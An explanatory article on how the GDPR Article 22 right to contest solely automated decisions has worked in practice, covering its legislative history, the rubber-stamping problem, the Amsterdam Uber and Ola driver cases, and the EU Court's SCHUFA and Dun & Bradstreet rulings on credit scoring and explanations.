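# How the right to contest automated decisions has worked in practice under data protection law

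## What the right promises and how it is meant to work

The right to contest an automated decision lets a person challenge a decision that software made about them on its own, such as the refusal of a loan or a job application, and ask for a human at the responsible organisation to look at it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied throughout the European Union since May 2018, sets out this right. The same article limits when an organisation may leave such decisions to software.

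The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is responsible for the resulting decisions. A *data protection authority* is the public regulator that handles complaints and can order changes or impose fines. A *solely automated decision* is one made about a person without real human involvement and with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions, and most of the trouble with it comes from determining whether human involvement is real.

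### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The idea is about four decades older than the GDPR. France's data protection act of 1978 barred public bodies and companies from judging someone's conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile. It also let people contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, trace the European rule to French insistence during the drafting of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 of that directive gave everyone the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

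A directive leaves each member state to write its own law, and the national laws differed. Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland generally banned such automated decisions. The United Kingdom gave people a right to object to them, and Italy banned some and gave people a right to object to others. The GDPR is a regulation, so it replaced these versions with a single text. The European Commission first proposed a rule on "measures based on profiling", meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The European Parliament changed this to a right to object to profiling, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, returned to something close to the directive.

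### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22(1) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets out the general rule that a person has "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, issued guidelines on the article (WP251). Their examples of legal effects include cancelling a contract and denying a social benefit. Refusing someone credit, a job or a university place can be similarly significant, but most targeted advertising is not.

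For years lawyers disagreed about whether paragraph 1 bans these decisions or only lets people opt out of them. Under a ban, a lender with no applicable exception breaks the law as soon as it lets software decide, even if no customer ever objects, whereas under an opt-out it breaks the law only if a customer objects and it refuses. Thouvenin and colleagues argued for the opt-out because paragraph 1 is worded as a right, it is in the chapter on individuals' rights, and the GDPR elsewhere requires controllers to tell people about automated decisions, which would be odd if those decisions were forbidden. They concede that the best argument for a ban is the exception for consent, which would be unnecessary under an opt-out because anyone content with an automated decision could simply not object. WP251 treats paragraph 1 as a ban, and Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reads the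 EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 as settling the matter in favour of a prohibition in principle, so the controller has to find an exception.

Paragraph 2 lists the exceptions:

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. WP251 reads "necessary" narrowly, so that an effective and less intrusive method rules the exception out. It does accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist.
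- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and itself lays down suitable safeguards. Detection of fraud and tax evasion is the usual example.
- **Explicit consent.** The person has expressly agreed.

Paragraph 3 requires the controller to give the affected person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. *Human intervention* means that a person at the controller examines the decision and has the power to change it. *Contestation* covers the affected person's challenge and the controller's duty to answer it.

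Paragraph 3 applies only to the exceptions for contract and consent. If software refuses someone's benefit claim under a national statute, that person must look for safeguards in that statute. WP251 calls for every such statute to include the same minimum safeguards, but paragraph 3 does not require it. Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. A controller may base these decisions on such data only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest with a basis in law, and safeguards are required in either case.

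This wording may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would have restructured Article 22. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (EDRi, 2026) found that a Council draft appeared to drop the restructuring. An explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions but loosens the exemption for contracts. Under a new recital (explanatory text that accompanies the binding articles), automation could count as necessary even where a human could have taken the decision. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) reported in October that the governments had agreed their position and would negotiate with Parliament. The camps there were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten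 entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The 2016 text stands until the Council and Parliament agree.

### A human before the decision and a human after it

Under Article 22, the legal effect of human involvement depends on when it happens. If a person takes part before the decision, weighing the software's output along with other things, the decision is not solely automated and the article does not apply. Thouvenin and colleagues note that decision-support systems are therefore outside its scope. If a person becomes involved only after the decision, the article applies in full, and that person's job is to answer a challenge.

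A controller can avoid the right to contest by involving a member of staff before the decision is made. Oddly, the customer of a lender that does this has fewer rights against a refusal than the customer of a lender that relies on software alone. This makes sense only if the member of staff properly considered the file, since the customer then already has much of what a challenge would bring. But controllers have a strong incentive to have staff merely glance at each file, which takes very little effort compared with reopening contested cases one by one.

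WP251 is meant to close this gap by stating that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human involvement counts only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The guidelines also tell controllers to record in their risk assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage. Mike draws a similar distinction from national cases, in which human review does not count if staff have no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it.

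Human review fails when the reviewer approves the system's output without assessing it independently, which is usually called *rubber-stamping*. Its opposite is *meaningful review*, by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. A *human in the loop*, meaning a person who must approve or can stop what an automated system does, may be doing either. A clerk who is free to disagree with the software may still almost never do so because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

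### One loan refusal in three set-ups

In a hypothetical case, Anna applies online for a loan of €10,000. The lender's software estimates the probability that each applicant will repay, and the lender approves only applicants who score above 0.90. Anna scores 0.84 because her credit file contains someone else's missed payment.

Suppose first that **software alone** refuses Anna. Article 22 applies, and the lender must rely on an exception, presumably contract or consent. She can then ask for a human to intervene, explain that the missed payment is not hers, and contest the refusal. She is also entitled to meaningful information about the system's logic, a copy of her data and the correction of any errors in it.

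In another version of the case, the lender has **a clerk who clicks approve**. The clerk sees the proposed refusal and the score on screen and confirms the refusal within seconds, as with nearly every other file. On the WP251 reading, Anna has the same rights as she had with software alone, but in practice her position is much worse. The lender will tell her that a member of staff took the decision and that Article 22 does not apply, so she has to argue about the clerk's role before she can argue about the missed payment. The lender holds all the useful evidence: the time spent on each file, the clerk's instructions, and the *override rate*, the share of all system outputs that staff change in routine work.

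Article 22 does not apply if **a clerk reassesses the file**, comparing the credit record with Anna's bank statements, and can lend despite the score. If the clerk refuses the loan, Anna has no right under the article to have a second person review the decision or to contest it. She keeps the general rights over her personal data, including access and correction. Correcting the credit file does not by itself oblige the lender to decide again, though it would help her with a new application.

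### Whether contesting requires a human at all

Even where the right plainly applies, its content is disputed. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) sets out four ways a controller might answer a challenge. A human could decide afresh and ignore the algorithm, or decide after considering both the algorithm's assessment and the data subject's objections. A human could also check the input data and the processing, then let the algorithm decide again. Finally, the algorithm could issue a new decision with no human involved.

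Whether the new decision can be fully automated depends on whether a person must invoke the safeguards in paragraph 3 together. If so, a human will probably have to take some part in it. If the safeguards are separate rights, someone could contest a decision without asking for human intervention, and a new automated decision would be enough. Parliament proposed wording that would have settled the point by promising "human assessment", but the final text left it out. Wachter and colleagues think separate rights may be the more sensible reading, since people sometimes want to state their view or speak to a human without contesting the decision. WP251 leans towards requiring human involvement. It treats human intervention as a key element and says the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person has added.

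The disagreement is probably narrower than it looks. On either reading, a controller must offer human intervention to those who ask for it, so a lender that only ever re-runs its software is in breach. It remains unclear what the controller must do when someone who does not know to ask for a human writes only "I contest this". Human review also has a drawback for the person contesting. Once a human has made the new decision, it is no longer solely automated, so the Article 22 safeguards do not apply to it. If the new decision were automated, the safeguards would still apply and the person could contest again.

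### The steps to a corrected decision

What counts as a wrong decision determines what a reviewer has to examine. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contestation from what computer scientists call recourse. An applicant seeking recourse accepts a refusal as correct and changes her circumstances, for instance by paying off a debt, whereas an applicant contesting the refusal maintains that it was a mistake.

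Their definitions, slightly simplified, fit Anna's case. Let *p* be the true probability that she repays, given her actual circumstances, let *q* be the model's estimate from the data on file, and let *τ* be the lender's threshold. By its own standard, the lender should lend if *p* > *τ*, but it actually lends if *q* > *τ*. If *q* = 0.84, *τ* = 0.90 and, say, *p* = 0.93, the lender refuses a loan it should have made, and Anna has grounds to challenge the refusal. A reviewer who only confirms that 0.84 is below 0.90 will find nothing wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should change a lender's mind: false data, overlooked facts that outweigh the score, and equally good models that give different results for the applicant. Anna can supply the first two if she knows what data the lender holds, but she has no way to produce the third.

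For Anna to get her loan, she has to pass five steps.

1. **She notices.** She must realise that software decided and suspect an error. The GDPR obliges controllers to disclose solely automated decisions and something of their logic, and court rulings on explanations show how much they must reveal.
2. **She knows of the right.** Wachter and colleagues point out that the GDPR's duties to inform people of their rights do not clearly extend to the right to contest. Surveys measure how many people have heard of it.
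3. **She asks.** WP251 requires a simple way to do so, and under Article 12 the controller has one month to respond, which it can extend by two more. Surveys and test requests show who asks and what comes back.
4. **She gets a meaningful review.** Court rulings and regulators' decisions bear on this, as do records of staff at work and experiments on reviewers.
5. **She gets a remedy.** The *reversal rate*, the share of contested decisions that change after review, is the natural measure, together with the orders that authorities and courts make.

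The right fails if any one step fails. If 80% of wrongly refused applicants got through each of the five steps, about 33% would end up with a corrected decision (0.8⁵). The reversal rate is also hard to interpret, because it covers only the people who reached a review. A low rate may mean that the original decisions were sound or that the reviewers rubber-stamped them.

If the lender still refuses, Anna can go to a data protection authority, a court, or both. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation with the decision maker, well before they reach court. A complaint to an authority under Article 77 of the GDPR costs her nothing. The authority investigates for her, which is especially useful when the lender holds the evidence about the clerk. It can order the lender to honour her request or fine it, but it cannot award her compensation, and any fine goes to the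 state. If the authority tells her nothing for three months, she can take it to court under Article 78.

If Anna sues the lender under Article 79, she controls the case but has to bear its costs and do much of the work of proving it. Article 82 lets her seek compensation for financial and non-financial harm if she can show that a breach caused it. An authority or a court can make the lender carry out the review it owed her, but the GDPR does not entitle her to the loan.

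## Court rulings on whether a human really decided

The most detailed rulings on whether a human took a real part in a decision come from Amsterdam, where Uber's European company is based. Drivers for Uber and for Ola, a rival ride-hailing app, sued there with support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British trade union, and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain the data companies hold about them. Some of the drivers had lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud. Others wanted to know how the apps distributed rides and set fares. Between 2021 and 2023, Amsterdam courts reached opposite conclusions about the same fraud review at Uber, mainly because they expected different proof from the company.

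### Uber's fraud review in the 2021 judgments

Uber told the Amsterdam district court that people made every final decision to close an account for fraud. Zwenne (2023), in *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie*, reproduces the court's description of the process from its judgment of 11 March 2021:

1. Software looks for activity that may be fraudulent and sends a signal. The app then blocks the driver until the driver contacts an Uber employee.
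2. Depending on how serious or prolonged the activity is, the driver gets a warning or a member of Uber's risk team investigates.
3. The investigator follows internal protocols that list indicators of different kinds of fraud, and can add other facts that seem relevant from experience.
4. If the investigator finds a consistent pattern of fraud, Uber can close the account for good, but only if two members of the team agree. If they disagree, a third investigates.

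ADCU filed the challenge in October 2020 on behalf of three drivers from the UK, and a second organisation represented a fourth from Lisbon, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The court considered the temporary block and the permanent closure separately, and the drivers lost on both. It assumed that software alone imposed the temporary block, but thought the block had no lasting effect and was not significant enough for Article 22, since drivers could end it by getting in touch. The permanent closure was not solely automated because two employees had to agree on it.

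The ruling depended largely on a rule of Dutch civil procedure. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that a statement the other side does not dispute counts as proven, and the drivers had not disputed Uber's account of its risk team. The court therefore did not need to ask how long the investigators spent on a file or how often they disagreed with the software. Gellert and colleagues called the case clear-cut because a whole team made the decisions.

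In a parallel judgment that month, the court did find a solely automated decision at Ola. When Ola's system classed a ride as invalid, it imposed a financial penalty on the driver with no human involved. The court considered the penalty significant because it affected the driver's rights under the contract, and it ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision. The drivers' claims about Ola's earnings profiles, detection of irregularities and assignment of trips failed, as did their claim about Uber's matching of drivers with passengers, because they had not shown that these systems affected them enough. Even so, Gellert and colleagues, who had expected the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions to have no practical effect, believed that the Ola judgment was the first in Europe to recognise a right to an explanation under the regulation.

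Another group of Uber drivers won by default because Uber did not defend the case. According to ADCU's *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate 'robo-fired' drivers*, the judgment covered five British drivers and one Dutch driver and was the first time a court had overturned an automated dismissal. The court declared that the deactivations were solely automated and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers within a week. Zwenne (2022) dates the judgment to 24 February 2021 and UK Human Rights Blog to 14 April. Whichever date is correct, it did not overturn the March judgment, which concerned different drivers. International Employment Lawyer reported that Uber would contest the default judgment.

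The default judgment is weak evidence about Uber's reviewers. A Dutch court that hears only one side generally grants the claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded, so nobody tested whether the reviewers did anything useful. The March judgment is not much better, because the court accepted Uber's description without verifying it.

### What Uber could not show on appeal

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases on 4 April 2023. By TaxiPoint's count, four drivers were contesting deactivation by Uber (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793), six wanted data from Uber (796) and three wanted data from Ola (804). In the deactivation case, the court re-examined the risk team and this time asked for evidence.

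In the passages that Zwenne quotes, the court left the burden of proof on the drivers, who had to assert, and if necessary prove, that software alone had made the decisions. But Uber had a heightened duty to substantiate its denial, because it held most of the information about any human involvement. This seems a sensible compromise, since a driver who receives a message closing his account cannot find out how the decision was made, whereas the company can produce its files and ask its employees.

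Three weeks earlier, in a case about whether Facebook had properly informed its users, the Amsterdam district court had put the burden of proof fully on the controller. It relied on the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires controllers to be able to show that they comply. If courts extended that approach to Article 22, a controller that failed to document its human reviews would lose even if the person challenging the decision had no evidence.

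Uber's description of its process had hardly changed. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a note by a Serbian law firm, mentions detection software with dozens of rules, followed by two members of the risk team working to internal protocols. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said that risk-team staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. But Uber could not produce examples or figures of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after the first warning and temporary block, and had then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' side. Uber's position was also at odds with its own privacy notice, which stated that the company used automated decision-making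 to deactivate users for fraud.

The Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that its employees in Kraków were not rubber-stamping. The court had no records of their work, so it could not establish that they were. This difference hardly matters to a person trying to use Article 22, but it makes the case weaker evidence of how human reviewers behave.

One of the four drivers lost, and his case shows what the court was prepared to accept. The differences, as BDK Advokati reports them, were these:

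| | Drivers 1, 2 and 4 | Driver 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's message | No details of the alleged breach | Described the conduct behind the closure |
| Contact before the closure | No evidence that Uber contacted them or let them give their side | A personal interview |
| Court's view of human involvement | Uber had not shown it | Sufficiently plausible |
| Article 22 | Uber infringed it | No infringement |
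| Request for information about the decision | Uber wrongly refused | Driver had not shown that Uber wrongly refused |

The drivers did not dispute that the interview had taken place, and the court accepted this as enough to show human involvement. An interview is reasonable evidence of that, because the interviewer has to know something about the file and the driver can mention things the software has no data on, such as a road closure that explains a strange route. But it does not prove that the review was meaningful. A scripted call by someone who had already decided would look much the same from outside, and two analysts who spent an hour on the trip records without phoning anyone would have had more trouble convincing the court.

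Driver 3 also ended up with fewer rights than the others, just as Anna does when a clerk reassesses her file. His interview before deactivation had to take the place of an appeal afterwards.

WageIndicator's summary of the deactivation case gives the court's reasoning correctly, but its closing paragraph wrongly states that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. The district court had reached that conclusion, and the Court of Appeal rejected it for three of the four drivers. WageIndicator also swaps two case numbers. The deactivation case is 793, and the Uber access case is 796.

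### The order to disclose and the €584,000 penalty

Uber had to give the three successful drivers the personal data behind their deactivations, in a form that let them check whether the data were accurate and whether Uber had used them lawfully. It also had to tell them which factors had entered the decision and what weight these had at an aggregate level. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, reads this as a duty to explain the actual decision, beyond how the software works in general. Uber and Ola had objected that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but the court found that this could not justify withholding everything, since the companies could disclose part of the information and still protect their secrets. In its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the EU Court of Justice took up the question of how much a controller must explain.

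Metikoš calls the judgments only a partial victory, because the court confined this right to solely automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. He argues that the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which covers access to information about automated decisions, can also apply when software plays a crucial part and a human signs off. The Austrian data protection authority read it that way in 2020, when it granted a request for this information although the decision was not solely automated. Under the Amsterdam reading, if a controller persuades the court that its reviewers played a real part in the decision, the person affected loses both the right to contest it under Article 22 and the right to learn how the software influenced the reviewers.

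Uber did not comply in full. On 5 October 2023 the district court found that it owed two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, €584,000 in penalties. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the winning side's press release, gives the rate as €4,000 a day, so the total covers 146 days of penalties. The court refused to cap the amount, so it would keep rising until Uber complied. Unlike a fine from a data protection authority, the money was due to the drivers.

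According to ADCU, Uber sent the drivers more information about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but told them nothing about the profiling or the automated part of the decision. Uber also argued again that the decisions had not been automated. The judge rejected that attempt to reopen the case and said Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. Uber maintained in public that specially trained staff had reviewed the drivers' accounts.

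By then, three years after the drivers first went to court, two of them still lacked the explanation they needed to challenge the fraud accusations properly. The drivers had noticed the problem, known their rights and asked, which are three of the five steps to a corrected decision, but had then spent those years arguing over whether they were entitled to a meaningful answer. They had the support of a union, a specialist organisation and lawyers. A driver acting alone would probably have given up after the first refusal.

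### Automated pay and ride allocation

In the data access case (number 796), the parties argued about the effects of automation, since Uber does not have staff approve each fare or ride offer. The district court had held in 2021 that the drivers had not shown that ride matching significantly affected them. The Court of Appeal disagreed because it looked at the decisions together. A driver loses little when one ride is offered to someone else, but the matching system determines how much work drivers get through Uber, and so what they earn. The court reasoned similarly about "upfront pricing", in which the system sets the fare before the trip. Uber sets every passenger's fare this way, and these small decisions together determine a driver's income.

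This extends Article 22 to decisions that are poorly suited to the right to contest. If a system underpays a driver by 50 cents on each of 4,000 trips a year, the driver loses €2,000. But the driver is unlikely to ask for human intervention over 50 cents, and a reviewer who looked at one fare would see nothing unusual. The error shows up only in the aggregate data, which only Uber can see.

A collective action fits this kind of harm better. In 2026, the Dutch courts' website published *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary by the foundation WIE International of its own claim against Uber. The claim covers everyone who has driven at least one trip through the Uber app since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom. The foundation argues that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention,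 and that none of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. It also objects to Uber using drivers' data to train its algorithms and transferring their data to the United States between August 2021 and November 2023. It wants Uber to stop the automated decisions, destroy the data used for them and compensate the drivers.

The foundation commissioned a preliminary estimate of the losses from Oxera, an economics consultancy. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers earned less per hour on balance, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% did, with an average loss of £5,337. These are one party's figures in a dispute that no court has decided. Drivers obtained the underlying data through access requests, and those who make such requests may well have the most reason to complain.

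If the case goes ahead on this basis, Uber's use of human reviewers will do little for its defence, and the dispute will probably depend on whether the exception for contracts applies. Uber could argue that it needs automation to perform its contracts with drivers because it cannot match millions of trips by hand. Under the strict reading in WP251, it would have to show that no less intrusive method would work, and a simpler pricing formula that uses less personal data is an obvious alternative. The Digital Omnibus contains a looser recital on necessity, which would make Uber's argument easier for future decisions.

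### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

At Uber, the software and the reviewers belonged to the same company. In consumer credit, a credit agency often calculates the score and a bank decides on the loan. Each can then say that Article 22 is the other's concern, the agency because it has not refused anyone a loan, and the bank because its employee takes the final decision.

A lender turned down a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (Noguera, 2024) reproduces the full judgment of the EU Court of Justice. According to the judgment, SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded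 as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of Hesse in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which in October 2021 asked the EU Court whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that it was, provided that the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. It reached this result by way of three conditions, all of which a case must meet before Article 22 applies:

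- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The Court read it broadly, because the recital behind Article 22 mentions that a decision "may include a measure", and held that it can include a calculated probability that someone will pay.
- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** No one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden already described it as automated.
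- **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** Here the Court relied on a finding by the Wiesbaden court that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases in which the score is too low.

The Court supported this reading by arguing that the alternative would leave a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal the only decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its logic to OQ, since it would not have made an automated decision about her. The bank might have that duty, but it could not fulfil it, because a bank generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score. Treating the score as a decision closes the gap, since SCHUFA must then qualify for an exception in Article 22 and provide the safeguards itself.

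Because the EU Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, SCHUFA needed a legal basis for its scoring. The only candidate in German law was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it, partly because the section regulates the use of scores and does not mention their calculation. The EU Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the section was compatible with EU law, and said that SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition if it was not.

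Noguera points out that companies had generally assumed Article 22 did not apply if a human took the last step. After the SCHUFA ruling, that assumption is unsafe. If Anna's score of 0.84 comes from a credit agency and her bank almost always follows such scores, Article 22 applies to the agency even though a clerk at the bank signs the refusal.

### Does the ruling stretch the word "decision"?

In ordinary language, a score is a prediction, and a decision is what somebody does about it. A credit agency that reports a repayment probability of 84% has not decided whether to lend, and it may not know the bank's threshold. SCHUFA made essentially this argument when it told OQ that its clients made the decisions. The wording of Article 22 gives the argument some support. It covers a decision based on "automated processing, including profiling", which suggests that profiling is an input to the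 decision, separate from the decision itself.

The objection also has a practical side, because under the Court's test, whether an agency has made a decision depends on what someone else later does with its score. The same score could be a decision if the bank receiving it follows it mechanically, but only information if the bank investigates each applicant. The agency therefore has to know how its clients behave to know its own legal position. The safeguards also fit the agency imperfectly. A reviewer there can delete a missed payment that belongs to someone else and recalculate the score, but cannot grant the loan and has no particular reason to look at Anna's bank statements.

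The Court could instead have left the meaning of "decision" unchanged and applied WP251 to the bank, treating its refusal as solely automated if its clerk always follows the score. That would have given OQ a right to human intervention from the company that could lend her money. But the bank still could not have told her how SCHUFA had calculated the score, which matters most to someone who suspects a mistake in the agency's file. The Court's approach seems better for access to information. The case for it is more mixed on contestation, and a person in OQ's position may need to challenge both the score and the refusal.

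"Draws strongly" is also hard to apply because the Court gave no figure for it. The Wiesbaden court's finding that low scores lead to refusal in almost all cases shows a strong correlation, but clerks could produce it with or without examining the files. Suppose an independent review would confirm 95% of the refusals that low scores suggest. A clerk who examines every file carefully would then refuse 95% of low scorers, while a clerk who never opens a file would refuse all of them. A court that sees only the refusal rates would have trouble telling the two clerks apart. It would do better to look at the other 5% of files, which contain something that contradicts the score, and ask how often the clerk noticed.

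In the Amsterdam appeal, the Court of Appeal asked what the reviewers had done and wanted examples. In SCHUFA, the EU Court asked how far the outcome depended on the automated score, and did not discuss how carefully the bank's employees worked. Careful review by an employee may therefore keep a bank's own decision outside Article 22, but not the score that the bank bought from an agency.

Noguera expected the reasoning in SCHUFA to spread from credit to insurance, housing, health and employment. Within weeks, it reached public administration. In December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied SCHUFA to the scores that the public employment service calculated for jobseekers, and made the outcome depend on how strongly the scores guided its counsellors. This extended the test beyond its original three-party situation, because the employment service both produced the scores and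 employed the people who used them. Although the argument that one company has the information while another takes the decision doesn't apply in such a case, a nominal human could still be used to avoid Article 22. That gives national courts reason to examine, as in Amsterdam, what information the staff had and what they did with it.

### What makes human intervention meaningful

Neither the Amsterdam Court of Appeal nor the EU Court drew up a list of criteria. The Dutch data protection authority came closer in its July 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention, which has four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. WP251 had focused on the reviewer's authority, competence and use of the relevant data. The Dutch headings also cover the conditions under which a reviewer works, and the facts of the two disputes show roughly what each heading could involve.

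Uber's arrangement looked strong on **people**. Its investigators could rule out fraud as well as confirm it, and no account was supposed to close unless two of them agreed. But adding reviewers only helps if they are more often right than wrong about the cases in which the software errs. Suppose the reviewers tend to trust the software, and each would independently confirm a false alarm 90% of the time. The first two would both confirm it in 81% of cases and disagree in 18%. If a third reviewer settles the disagreements, they would confirm the false alarm in about 97% of cases (0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9), compared with 90% for a single reviewer.

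**Technology and design** determine what a reviewer can notice. A bank clerk who receives a score without the factors behind it cannot see that it includes someone else's missed payment, even with ample time and authority. SCHUFA's insistence on trade secrecy limited OQ's access to her data, and it would have been the same obstacle for an employee at the bank. A better screen would show the main reasons for the score and the sources of the data, and let the clerk record facts that the model had left out.

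In the Amsterdam case, the most useful evidence about the process was whether Uber had heard the driver before closing the account. Drivers already had to contact Uber to lift a temporary block, which gave it an obvious opportunity to ask about the suspicious trips. The Court of Appeal wanted to see cases in which such a conversation had influenced the result. Timing matters because an employee who hears from the driver only after the account is closed has to admit a mistake to reopen it. Workload matters too, because a reviewer with a target of several hundred files a day will not have time to phone drivers.

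**Governance** covers who is responsible for the arrangement and how they check that it works. Uber lost largely because it could describe its protocols but had no examples or figures to show that they made a difference. A company in its position could record the reasons for each decision, the time spent on each file and the cases in which staff departed from the software's signal. These records would still leave some doubt, because a low override rate is as ambiguous as a low reversal rate. A more informative check is to put files with known errors into the reviewers' normal queue and count how many they catch.

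## Court rulings on the explanation needed to contest

Anyone who contests a decision has to say what is wrong with it, which is hard without knowing the grounds. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave the example of online recruitment assessments that show the employer a more detailed result than the candidate, which makes it difficult or impossible for the candidate to mount a defence. A candidate who can only write "I disagree" also gives the reviewer nothing new to check, so the reviewer will probably confirm the result.

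The safeguards listed in Article 22(3) of the GDPR do not include an explanation. Recital 71 includes one, but recitals are not binding. Article 15(1)(h), part of the general right of access to one's own data, fills this gap. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions, and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information without waiting for a request.

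Article 15 of the GDPR uses the same wording as Articles 13 and 14, so some lawyers thought it required the same content. *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg* (Metikoš, 2025) recounts how Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that Article 15 gives people only a general description of the system. On that reading, a loan applicant could learn that the lender looks at payment history, but not that a missed payment had led to the refusal. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further in 2023 and ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind individual deactivations. The EU Court of Justice settled the point in 2025.

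### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose from a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman, identified as CK in the court papers, after an automated credit check by the company now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) found her not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her.

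On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found against D&B. The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", which did not enable her to understand how the score had come about. Once the decision was final and enforceable, CK asked the City of Vienna, the responsible authority, to enforce it. The city refused because it thought D&B had done enough, although D&B had sent her nothing further since the ruling.

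CK challenged the city's refusal before the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to hand over. The expert asked for four things as a minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

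D&B would also have to list the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the rest.

The expert had good reason to want enough material to recalculate the score. The information D&B had sent CK showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the phone operator had received a profiling result that rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the EU Court whether Article 15 let CK check if the explanation was true.

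### What an explanation must contain

The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that, when a decision is fully automated, the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR is to enable people to express their view and contest the decision. They therefore have a right to an explanation of how the system works and of the result it produced in their case. The controller must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from this duty.

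Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. Given a formula with 40 coefficients, CK would have complete information but still not know which data had led to the refusal of her contract. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. For instance, Anna's lender could tell her in one sentence that without the missed payment she would have scored 0.93 and got the loan, which would lead her straight to the error.

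The Court gave CK less help with verifying the explanation. D&B had to explain any difference between the actual profiling and the version it had described. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, and it left checking the input data to the ordinary right to see one's own data. Metikoš objects that technical details can help a computer scientist examine a system critically, even if they mean nothing to the person affected. He reads the judgment as denying access to such details. The Court's wording is a little less restrictive, since a formula that is insufficient by itself could still accompany a plain explanation. The person affected needs the plain explanation to know what to argue, and someone helping them would need the formula to check whether that explanation is true.

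CK won an enforceable order in October 2019. More than five years later, she had a much clearer statement of what D&B had to explain to her, and her case went back to the court in Vienna to apply it.

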